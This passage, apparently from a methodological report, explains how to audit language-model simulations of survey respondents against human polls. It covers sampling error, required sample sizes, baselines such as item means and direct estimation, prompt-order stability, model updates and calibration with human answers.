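The typical error here is the *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared error. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Removing the lean leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and about 5.2 for the polls. With only 14 races, that 0.8-point difference could easily be chance. Much of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from leaning further than the polls in the same direction. The researchers had adjusted their mix of personas to match the 2024 election, so an outdated electorate may explain part of the lean.

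The test is better evidence that the simulation didn't beat the polls than that it did much worse. It is also weak evidence of how well the simulation would work for most other uses. An election result has no sampling error, but it covers only one question, and voters are not a cross-section of any group.

For individual groups of voters, Verasight had to use a human poll as its benchmark. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. Its errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Their votes are hard to infer from party or past behaviour, like those of the pure independents on whom GPT-3 did little better than chance.

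### The Pew Research Center test

Pew published the most direct recent test of digital twins against a good survey on September 30, 2026. The study examined whether AI-generated data can duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. Each twin answered once, based on a real person's profile and earlier answers, and the researchers compared the results with people's own answers. They also compared AI models with each other and looked separately at how the twins handled timely topics, factual knowledge and expressions of certainty.

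The twins exaggerated group differences and gave near-unanimous answers to some questions. Smith reports that they were also especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

When the error is larger for a smaller group, the benchmark can be part of the reason, because a survey with fewer members of the group gives a less precise figure. But this can't explain the errors on Republicans, who make up a large part of any national sample. Verasight's early test also had large errors for Black respondents, as high as 15 points on disapproval of Trump, according to FlowingData. With 150 Black respondents and typical weighting, the standard error would be about 5 points, so an error that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

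Groups that combine several traits may be even harder to simulate accurately. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy falls substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. This suggests that models are least useful for simulating people whom surveys struggle to reach, contrary to what other writers had hoped.

The groups Pew found difficult may not be the difficult ones for another system. THESEUS was 13.8 points off for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It pulled every group towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated differences. Its error for the public as a whole was only 6.6 points. Errors towards an even split partly cancel when groups are combined. If 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support a policy, and a model estimates 76 and 22 percent, it is off by 14 points for Democrats and 12 for Republicans.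 If the parties are equal in size, it is off by only 1 point for the two combined.

Pew has a stake in the question too, because its work depends on interviewing people. Deane describes real people answering its surveys as part of its primary commitment. But the Pew researchers published their prompts and the full list of facts in each twin's profile, so others can repeat the test. Their main findings also agree with those of academic groups that don't run polls. For example, the exaggerated differences resemble what Chen and colleagues found with single-answer prompts.

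### How large a gap chance can produce

Once a suitable survey exists, the auditor has to decide whether a gap between it and the model is an error or just chance. Suppose that 62 percent of the 250 group members in a survey agree with a statement, and the model estimates 70 percent. The *standard error* describes how much the survey's figure would typically differ from the true one because the survey asked only some members:

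standard error = √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who agree, n is the number of members, and d is the *design effect*, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. In a simple random sample, d is 1 and the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 250), or 3.1 points. With a design effect of 1.5, the standard error is 3.8 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 167 people. The 8-point gap is then about 2.1 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54.6 to 69.4 percent, so the model's 70 percent falls just outside it.

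Design effects of this size are normal. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for its January 2026 survey of 8,512 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.06 points, so the design effect is about (1.4/1.06)², or 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for the survey about AI, which had 5,119 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points. These figures are for whole samples, and the design effect within one group can be smaller or larger. With a design effect of 1.7, the gap in the example would be exactly two standard errors.

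The model's figure can also have sampling error. If it comes from 250 simulated respondents, its standard error is about 2.9 points. Combining this with the survey's standard error, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 4.7 points, so a gap of 8 points is only 1.7 standard errors. Simulating more people easily reduces this part of the uncertainty, but it can't correct the model's mistakes. When Verasight increased THESEUS's simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 people, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

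A gap of two standard errors on one question suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model is wrong. In an audit of 20 questions, even a perfect model should show a gap at least that large on about one of them. A perfect model would also have an average error above zero. If the standard error is 3.8 points, the survey's figures will differ from the true values by about 3 points on average (0.8 × 3.8), so a perfect model would appear to be off by that much.

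Sampling error in the survey may explain part of some alarming results. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that the company's first silicon samples came within 4 points on frequently asked political questions, but were off by 10 points on average for subgroups and by up to 30 points for the smallest. If a subgroup has only 20 respondents, opinions are evenly divided and the design effect is 1.5, the standard error is about 14 points, so even a perfect model would appear to be off by about 11 points on average. This probably has little effect on the results for Verasight's larger subgroups, but the survey may account for as much of the 30-point error as the model does.

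### How many members an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect an error of 5 points. The survey has to be large enough that a gap of that size stands out, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true error equalled exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed gap below the line about half the time. To detect the error 80 percent of the time, the auditor needs another 0.84 standard errors of room. So 5 points must equal 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error can be at most about 1.8 points. Solving the formula for n gives

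n = d × p × (1 − p) × (2.8 / error)²

If 62 percent agree and the design effect is 1.5, the required sample is 1.5 × 0.62 × 0.38 × (2.8/0.05)², or about 1,110 members. The next table repeats the calculation for errors of other sizes and shows how many people an ordinary national survey would have to interview to find that many members of a group that makes up 2 percent of adults.

| Error to detect | Members needed | Interviews needed without an oversample |
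|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 3,080 | about 154,000 |
| 5 points | about 1,110 | about 55,000 |
| 8 points | about 430 | about 22,000 |
| 10 points | about 280 | about 14,000 |

The survey of 250 members would detect a 5-point error only about a quarter of the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore very weak evidence that the model is accurate, and should not count as a pass. A stricter rule is to pass the model only if the whole 95 percent interval for its error lies between −5 and +5 points. In the example, that interval extends more than 7 points on either side of the observed gap, so no model could pass. The survey would need at least 540 respondents for even a model that matched it exactly to pass.

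Comparisons between groups need still more people. If a survey has 250 members of each of two groups, and each group's figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 5.3 points. A real difference of 10 points would have an interval of about 0 to 20, so it would be hard to tell a model that doubled the difference from one that erased it.

Combining questions can help when the auditor cares about the average error across a topic rather than the error on each question. But the same people answer every question, so if the sample is unusually conservative, the results on many questions will shift at once. Asking 250 people twenty questions therefore gives a much less precise estimate than asking 5,000 people one question.

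### Groups that national surveys barely reach

A group that makes up 2 percent of adults would have about 100 members in Pew's survey about AI, unless Pew oversampled it. Combining panels is one way to reach more members. For a survey in May 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) added 2,483 people from three other organisations' panels to 10,091 from its own. The same group would have about 250 members among these 12,574 respondents, which is only as many as in the example above. A group half that size would have about 125.

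Communities and the organisations that work with them sometimes run their own surveys. In the United States, advocacy organisations run the U.S. Transgender Survey, which had more than 92,000 respondents in 2022. TransPop, a study that looked for transgender adults in random samples of the whole population between 2016 and 2018, found 274. The U.S. Transgender Survey's respondents, however, chose to take part after hearing about it, often through community groups or online. People who have little contact with other transgender people, or who don't want to discuss the subject, were probably less likely to hear of it or answer it.

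The two kinds of error combine like this:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

For a question on which a group is evenly divided, the standard error is about 0.2 points with 92,000 respondents and 3.7 points with 274 respondents and a design effect of 1.5. The large survey therefore estimates the share of the group that holds an opinion more accurately only if its recruitment biases the answer by less than about 3.7 points. Adding respondents doesn't reduce that bias, and researchers can't measure it from the survey's own data. The smaller survey dates from 2018, and opinions and circumstances may have changed a good deal since then.

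A community survey is still useful for parts of an audit. It is a good source of experiences and reasons that outsiders wouldn't think of, and of wording that members find natural. It can also reveal answers that the model leaves out. If 15,000 members report something that no simulated member ever does, biased recruitment hardly justifies the omission, even though nobody knows the exact share in the group. The survey is much weaker evidence that 30 percent rather than 20 percent of the group hold some opinion. It also shouldn't be used to measure how the group differs from one surveyed by random sampling, because the difference in recruitment could look like a difference in opinion.

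If both kinds of survey exist, an auditor can weight the large one to match the mix of ages, regions and education in the small random sample. A few identical questions in both surveys would then give a rough idea of the remaining bias. With 274 people in the smaller survey, though, this check could miss a bias of several points.

A survey can be both community-controlled and randomly sampled. In Canada, First Nations organisations run the First Nations Regional Health Survey and can select participants from communities' membership lists. Most groups have no such list. The survey also leaves out First Nations people who live outside these communities, and it mainly covers health and living conditions, so it can't show whether a model represents First Nations people's views on, say, a pipeline. Communities may also set conditions on who uses their data, so an auditor should ask before pasting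 individual answers into a company's model, even for a test.

Common survey methods leave out some disabled people. Some online questionnaires don't work with screen readers, telephone surveys exclude many deaf people, and surveys of private households miss people in institutions. If a relative answers instead, the survey no longer meets the condition that members of the group speak for themselves. The auditor may have to pay for easy-to-read questions or interviewers who sign, which makes each answer much more expensive than in an ordinary poll.

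The largest potential savings from simulation are often for groups that have no adequate benchmark, and Kennedy and colleagues' result suggests that models are also less accurate for uncommon groups. A good score for the general population doesn't show that a model is accurate for one of these groups. Without a survey of the group, an auditor can still reject a simulation, for example because its subgroup estimates are inconsistent, but can't show that it represents the group.

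### Which groups researchers have checked

Published research is less useful for small groups than its volume suggests. Sen and colleagues searched for papers that were online before December 2024 and recorded which groups each paper studied and what it concluded. Of the 211 papers, 29 percent concluded that models represent people's demographics well, 34 percent had mixed results, 32 percent were negative, and the rest drew no conclusion.

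Of the papers with positive conclusions, 30 percent reported only an overall result, without evaluating models across several demographic categories or within one. A model that gets the overall average right can still be wrong about every group, as models K and L were in the first section's example. Among the positive papers, 35 percent didn't specify the gender categories they used, and 47 percent didn't specify the racial categories. Papers with negative conclusions included more marginalised groups. Only 22 percent of all the studies included genders other than men and women.

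The review also recorded which population each paper was about:

| Population studied | Papers | Share with a positive conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied by the categories | 34 | 14% |
| Other specific populations | 39 | 23% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

About 34 of the roughly 61 positive conclusions come from papers that never identify the people the model is supposed to represent. Of the 136 papers that do identify them, even if only by implication, about 20 percent reach a positive conclusion. Nearly two thirds of these 136 papers concern only the United States.

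Sen and colleagues think that such gaps have given people an inflated idea of how well models represent groups. The figures fit that view, but part of the pattern may have another explanation. The review counted a paper as positive if it reduced a model's bias, and such papers may often not be about any particular population. As with the classic bias benchmarks, a less biased model isn't necessarily a more representative one, so the review may have credited some of these papers with a claim about representation that they didn't make. Only 23 percent of the 211 papers were about simulation, while 43 percent were about models that give advice.

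The simulation papers covered a more balanced range of demographic traits than the others. Still, someone who wants to simulate a small or marginalised group will often find no earlier test of that group, or only one that reports a result for "race" without listing the races. Most of the large audits described here came after the review's search ended, and they report their categories in more detail. But they too concentrate on traits that national surveys record for thousands of people, such as age, education and party. Ratto's ten surveys also came only from the United States and Canada.

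## Baselines and repeat runs

Even a good survey yields only a score, such as "80 percent of answers correct". The score means little until someone compares it with what simpler methods achieve and with how consistently people answer. Suppose a model predicts how 100 people answered two yes-or-no questions, and gets 80 people right on each:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| People in favour | 85 | 52 |
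| Model's correct predictions | 80 | 80 |
| Correct if everyone gets the most common answer | 85 | 52 |
| Reduction in errors | −33% | 58% |

The last row is the *proportionate reduction in error*, which is the baseline's errors minus the model's, divided by the baseline's. On the first question it is (15 − 20)/15, so the model makes a third more errors than the baseline, which ignores the profiles. On the second question, the model makes fewer than half as many errors as the baseline.

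The model's predictions for the first question may still be informative. If it predicts "favour" for 75 of the 85 supporters and 10 of the 15 opponents, it gets the group's share exactly right and correctly identifies 5 opponents. Assigning 15 "oppose" answers at random would identify about 2, and giving everyone the most common answer would identify none.

### Yardsticks from below and above

One baseline gives every respondent the most common answer, or the average on a rating scale. A lookup table by demographics is harder to beat, and no model clearly beat it in Chen and colleagues' study. *Direct estimation* means asking the model for the group's figure without simulating individuals, as a distribution prompt for a whole group does. If direct estimation is more accurate than simulation, simulating respondents has not improved the estimate.

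The first three baselines require real answers to the same question, which don't exist for a new question. A simulation that does worse than these baselines may still be useful for new questions, but its score is no evidence that the model can distinguish between people. Direct estimation needs no human answers, so it is always available as an alternative to simulation.

Another easy comparison is to run the simulation without the persona. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up a silicon sample. Its benchmark was how well one half of the human data predicted correlations in the other half. Silicon samples often matched this benchmark, but the set-ups that beat it most often used little or no demographic information, so the personas can hardly explain their success.

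The usual upper benchmark for a model's accuracy is how often people repeat their own answers. If they do so 82 percent of the time, a model that is right 80 percent of the time looks nearly as good as asking them again. But accuracy can exceed this benchmark. Suppose everyone has an 85 percent chance of answering "favour" on any occasion. Two answers from the same person then agree only 74.5 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), while predicting "favour" for everyone is right 85 percent of the time. A model can therefore score close to the human repeat rate and still do worse than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

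### How far models beat the most common answer

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested models on 30 policy questions that more than 17,000 Americans had answered in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The paper is an unfinished draft, with 18 models in its abstract but about 30 in its tables, from ones small enough for a laptop to commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72 percent of people's answers and reduced errors by 35 percent, compared with 60.5 percent and 7 percent for the weakest.

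These figures imply that the baseline was right about 57 percent of the time. That is surprisingly low, given that the questions include background checks for gun buyers, which a large majority of Americans support. The researchers may have used one answer for all 30 questions instead of each question's own majority answer. If so, the models' real advantage is smaller than the one reported in the draft.

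Group estimates were also inaccurate. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest average error, was 8 points off on a typical question. Shor and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on party to predict opinions on every issue, and used people's other characteristics much less accurately. When the researchers combined each person's answers to all the questions into a position on a single scale, 26 of 27 models put the parties too far apart.

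The draft's evidence that models do worse on rarer groups, a finding mentioned earlier, comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone and is mixed:

| Group | People | Average error | Questions with the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 27 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 15 of 30 |

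By average error, GPT-3.5 did slightly better on Black Republicans than on White ones, so a group's party seems to affect accuracy more than its rarity. But for Black Republicans, it got the majority's position wrong on half of the questions. This may be because they are more evenly divided, so a smaller error is enough to reverse the majority. Either way, GPT-3.5 is not a reliable source on what Republicans of any race think.

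### Why richer personas add little about individuals

A common response to poor results is to give the model more facts about each person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* tested this with simulated respondents that other researchers had built for four sets of human data. The baseline was the *item mean*, the average of other participants' answers to the same question. It uses no information about the person, but it was more accurate than the simulated respondents on all four datasets. In the table, 100 means exact agreement with people's answers. The studies measured accuracy in different ways, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

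| Human data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 studies of digital twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey of 2,058 people | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5 14B, further trained | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The scores in the last column give no credit for knowing the average answer to each item. If the average rating of a policy is 60 out of 100 and one person gives it 80, their deviation is +20. The researchers subtracted the item mean from both people's answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. A model that predicts 60 for everyone scores zero, even if most answers are close to 60.

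The second row covers the twins of over 2,000 people described earlier, whose makers reported accuracy at 88 percent of the human level. In the new analysis, people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The twins' accuracy was 89 percent of that figure, and the accuracy of the item mean was 93 percent of it.

The people in this survey had answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variance in their deviations was stable. The rest was noise that no prediction could explain. A person's own earlier answer would explain about 37 percent (0.612²) because it contains noise too, and the twins explained 5 percent.

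Of the 61 percentage points in the stable part, 55 come from people's reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The other 6 come from some people giving higher ratings than others to nearly everything. A persona prompt that lists someone's age, education and personality gives little information about tastes like these.

In the studies of digital twins, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of individual differences with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographic facts and only 4.4 percent with each person's full survey record. Reassigning each person's predictions to someone else in the same study reduced the 4.4 percent almost to zero, so the model was using the facts about each person. None of the other models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, beat GPT-4.1.

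The problem lies partly in the language model, since a simple statistical model given the same records and other participants' answers to the question explained 9 percent in those studies and 15 percent in the survey of 2,058 people. The rest is probably because the records rarely bear on the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific part that the twins captured was 13.4 percent of the variance, compared with 0.4 percent on 29 others. Persona designers should therefore look for a few facts close to the topic before adding hundreds of general ones.

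In the studies of digital twins, further training on human answers made GPT-4.1's answers more varied but its individual predictions worse. The spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, while the question-specific part it captured fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance, so an auditor who checked only variety would have recorded an improvement.

Of the 52 empirical papers the researchers reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported the item mean as a baseline.

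### Asking for the group's figure instead

People who want group estimates may not mind poor individual predictions, but for them the alternative to compare against is direct estimation, which simulates no people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found that direct estimation could match published survey results better than panels of simulated people described by four demographic facts. A good match therefore doesn't show that the simulated people resemble real ones.

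*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compares the two methods using the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey. The survey scores loneliness from 3 to 9 using three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. In randomly recruited samples from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over. Three models either answered as one adult of a given age and country, 150 times per group, or estimated the share of the group with each score. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means younger people are lonelier.

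| Source | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| Mistral Small 4, simulated | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Small 4, direct | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
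| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

Mistral's simulated old people were lonelier than its young ones in every country, and Terra's were lonelier in two. This fits the stereotype of lonely old age, though Li and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. When asked directly, Terra gave the correct direction of the age difference in every country and was almost exactly right in France and Italy. So Terra could produce the correct pattern, but the persona prompt didn't elicit it.

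DeepSeek's simulation seems to be the exception, but its accuracy is partly accidental. In France, its younger adults averaged 4.34 instead of 5.05 and its older adults 3.40 instead of 4.06. Both averages were about 0.7 too low, so the difference between them was nearly right. DeepSeek's direct estimates of the averages had smaller errors. Its simulated figures are also less certain because 6 to 9 of the 50 answers from older adults were unusable under one of the three wordings.

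The simplest baseline ignores age and gives both groups the same score. In France, a score of 4.55 for both would be off by about 0.5 for each, or half the real gap. The simulated respondents did worse than this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country, missing the two averages by more than half the gap. The direct estimates did better than the baseline in 11 of 12.

Direct estimation may have benefited from memorised results, since the survey dates from 2022. The results also depended on which survey was used. With an opt-in sample, the real French gap was only 0.52, and the better method changed for two of the three models there.

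### Changes that should not matter

*Stability* is the degree to which a result stays the same when someone changes a detail that should make no difference. For example, the order of facts in a persona prompt shouldn't matter, because a real person's opinions don't depend on whether a researcher lists their age or their religion first. But people sometimes choose differently when the answer options are reordered, so a simulation's answers should shift about as much as theirs do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) applies the same principle to repeated questions and counts it as a fault if a model repeats its earlier answers more often than people repeat theirs.

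Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts in 200 people's profiles into 100 random orders and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 30 questions for each order. On 13 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were more than 10 points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest, or to save the woman's life, ranged from 21 to 41 percent.

Such ranges are set by the two most extreme of 100 results. The standard deviation across orders was between 1.3 and 4 points, so two randomly chosen orders would typically differ by about 1.5 to 4.5 points. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. If GPT-3.5 sampled new answers in each run, the share for 200 people could have a standard deviation of up to about 3 points even with the order unchanged. An auditor should also repeat a single order many times to separate the two causes.

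In a small test on France, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. Terra's estimate changed from older people being lonelier to younger people being lonelier, while the direction of the age difference stayed the same for the other two models. With only six answers per group, the test suggests that option order may matter but doesn't establish it.

Rewording a persona prompt can change the results. The loneliness study used three introductions that differed almost only in whether they asked the model to "answer as" an adult or "take the perspective of" one. Terra's estimated age gap in Sweden ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across the three. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models. Presenting the persona's traits as interview answers, or implying them with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", brought the models' opinions closer to survey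 results and reduced stereotyping.

With enough prompt wordings, one will match the survey well by luck, so a prompt chosen for its match has to pass a test on questions or people that were not used to choose it.

An audit applies to one dated version of a model and has to be repeated after an update. Developers don't always change a model's name when they update it. Neumann and colleagues had three versions of GPT-3.5, from June 2023 to January 2024, rate how harmful various claims were on a six-point scale. Between the first two versions, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans shifted by about 2 points. On claims about abortion, simulated men's ratings shifted by 1.25 points and simulated women's hardly changed, so the update also changed the gap between them. A company that repeated its simulation each quarter could have reported this as a change in public opinion.

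### Replacing the whole identity

A simulation that ignored the persona would pass every test that reorders or rewords the profile, so an auditor also has to check that answers change when they should. The swap test described earlier changes one fact at a time. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) instead replaced the persona's whole demographic identity, which shows how much the demographic description can affect the answers in total.

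Robbani's study used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and Pew survey data on 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much closer the model came to group B's real answers when the prompt described B instead of A. The distance depends on how many of the model's answers would have to move to match the real ones, and how far along the scale. The model's typical error was about 0.37, and naming the right group reduced it by about 0.004, or less than 2 percent. For a version trained to follow instructions, the reduction was 3.9 percent.

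A simulation of young Democrats may match a survey because the model's answers reflect something specific to young Democrats, or because it gives everyone answers that happen to suit them. If the answers barely change when the model simulates old Republicans, the second explanation is more likely. Robbani measured only net movement towards the correct group's answers. Shifts in the wrong direction cancel shifts in the correct direction, so the answers may have moved by more than 0.004.

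As with Terra and loneliness, the language model contained more information about the groups than its simulated answers showed. Robbani examined the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and found places where groups with similar real opinions had similar activations. A simple statistical model's predictions from these activations were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the language model's own answers. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still, even though this method uses no information about the group being predicted.

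Mistral-7B's insensitivity to the persona is probably not typical of newer models. Suchecki and Florès found the opposite problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, whose answers depended too much on the profile. Auditors therefore also need to compare the size of the change in answers with the real difference between the two groups of people.

### Repeatable but inaccurate

Repeating a whole study is the most thorough stability test. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr surveyed people about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a new human sample. Alongside the survey, they generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covers 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research centre blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026).

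How the researchers generated the respondents made a large difference to consistency between waves:

| Source | Average rate of passing the consistency checks |
|---|---|
| Many respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample from them | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

By this measure, the third method was as repeatable as surveying people. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. The human samples were opt-in samples from Prolific, so they represent the public imperfectly. That is unlikely to explain such low agreement, because the three human samples agreed well with each other.

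Repeating a run averages out random errors but does not remove systematic ones. If a model overstates older people's loneliness by 2 points every time, a thousand runs will produce a very narrow margin of error around the wrong number. Poor repeatability is still useful evidence, because if a result changes from week to week, it must be wrong in at least some weeks.

### Checks that need no human data

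The published version of Neumann and colleagues' checks covers more models than the version described earlier, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and has recalculated figures. None of the nine models passed every check.

The weaker logical test only requires the "average" opinion to lie between those of the groups. The stronger test, which is new here, requires a single mix of men and women to explain the averages for all claims on a topic. Suppose simulated men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2, women at 4 and the average person at 3. The population must then be half women. If men rate another claim at 1, women at 5 and the average person at 4.6, it must be 90 percent women. Both averages pass the weaker test, but together they fail the stronger one because they can't describe the same population.

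The researchers ran these tests on 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Only 12 had an average that fell between the scores for men and women on at least 80 percent of claims, the threshold they chose, and only 19 passed the stronger test. Some of these failures may be trivial. When a model gives men 3.0 and women 3.1, an average of 3.2 fails just as an average of 5 would.

The third check is the earlier comparison with experts' expectations on abortion and on trivial claims. It helped somewhat in identifying real errors, since models that showed small gaps in this check also tended to understate the gaps found in a small human survey.

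Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model that rates everything 2 points too low for both sexes can pass all the logical tests, because its errors are consistent. Expert expectations can themselves be stereotypes, and a model that reproduces those stereotypes will pass. The expectations also give little indication of how large a difference should be. In the human survey, women rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points more harmful than men did. The gap was 3.4 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, yet both models met the expectation that the sexes would differ.

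## Whether passing an audit justifies the simulation

An organisation that simulates a group usually wants to know about questions the group has not answered, so a passed audit supports the simulation only through an argument like this:

1. The model's answers matched the group's on the audited questions.
2. The new questions resemble the audited ones in every respect that affects accuracy.
3. Neither the model nor the group has changed since the audit.
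4. The remaining error is too small to change the decision.
5. Therefore, the organisation may use the simulation for that decision.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, for unrelated reasons, should be only about 66 percent sure that all four are true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Whether the match shows skill

A model may match the audited answers only because it memorised them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether digital twins favour a preselected option, as people often do. The twins did so strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one, so an auditor who used only the published experiment would have passed them.

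Auditors can respond by using only human answers that the model can't have seen, and models have done well on some tests that meet this condition. In a 2026 *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, including for experiments that were not public when its training data ended. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

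An auditor can also look for memorisation by falsifying facts in the prompt. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* changed the figures on people's own willingness to act in different countries, making high figures low and low figures high. All four models' predictions got worse. Llama's correlation with the real figures fell from 0.51 to 0.06, and Claude's from 0.47 to 0.24. So the models were using the figures in the prompt, although Claude seems to have relied more than Llama on other information, which could include memorised facts about each country.

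### From audited questions to new ones

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that a language model that can answer one question often cannot answer a similar one, though people tend to assume it can. A model may define a concept correctly and then fail to recognise examples of it. In a large set of repeated psychology and management experiments that they describe, the share of main effects that models reproduced also fell from 77 to 42 percent when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender. An audit of questions about shopping is therefore weak support for simulating answers about discrimination.

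An auditor can avoid judging similarity by listing every question the simulation might have to answer and choosing at random which ones to put to real people. The audited questions then represent the whole list, including any that the model has memorised. Suppose the list has 200 questions, the auditor tests 30, and the model is never off by more than 10 points. If 17 of the 200 questions had larger errors, a random 30 would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. The audit therefore can't rule out larger errors on about one question in twelve, but it gives the auditor a numerical limit, which judging similarity can't. That limit applies only to questions on the list, so it wouldn't cover a question raised by an unexpected scandal next month.

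### Changes in the model or the group

Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* study, points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice. The updates to GPT-3.5 showed how much such changes can alter simulated opinions.

A newer model can also give less varied answers than the one it replaces. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, originally simulated people with GPT-4o and repeated the analysis in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt gave only demographic facts, GPT-4o's answers were almost as varied as people's, but the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was only 70 percent of the human figure. A company that upgraded without a new audit could have lost much of the variety it had checked for.

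Users can prevent changes to the model by running one with downloadable weights on their own computers. Otherwise, they can repeat a fixed set of audit questions before each use and stop if the answers have shifted. Changes in the simulated group are harder to detect because only its members can reveal them. A practical solution is to give each audit an expiry date and list events that would make it expire sooner, such as a new law on the topic.

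### Errors that matter to the decision

Small errors in predicting individuals can produce a large error in the estimated difference between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group favour a law, and 50 of 100 in another. A model predicts 90 people in each group correctly. If its ten errors in the first group all turn opponents into supporters, and its ten errors in the second all turn supporters into opponents, the simulated shares are 70 and 40 percent, and the gap between the groups grows from 10 to 30 percentage points.

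Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment in which labels from a 90 percent accurate model biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

The remedy is to identify the figure the decision depends on and measure the model's error in that figure. Sometimes a large error is acceptable. Suppose a shop will stock a product if at least 20 percent of customers want it. An error of 12 points would not change the decision if the simulation gives 45 percent, but it could if the simulation gives 25 percent.

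This reply still depends on the error for the new question being about as large as for the audited ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee this without human answers to the new question, and that anyone with such a guarantee would have little need for the simulation.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Hullman and colleagues therefore contrast two ways of drawing conclusions about people from simulated answers. One treats simulated and human answers as interchangeable after they have matched in a related case, as the argument above does. They consider this useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. The other, *statistical calibration*, doesn't assume that the model is accurate. Researchers put the new question to a sample of real people, have the model predict the same people's answers, and use the comparison to correct the result:

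corrected estimate = H − λ × (S_same − S_all)

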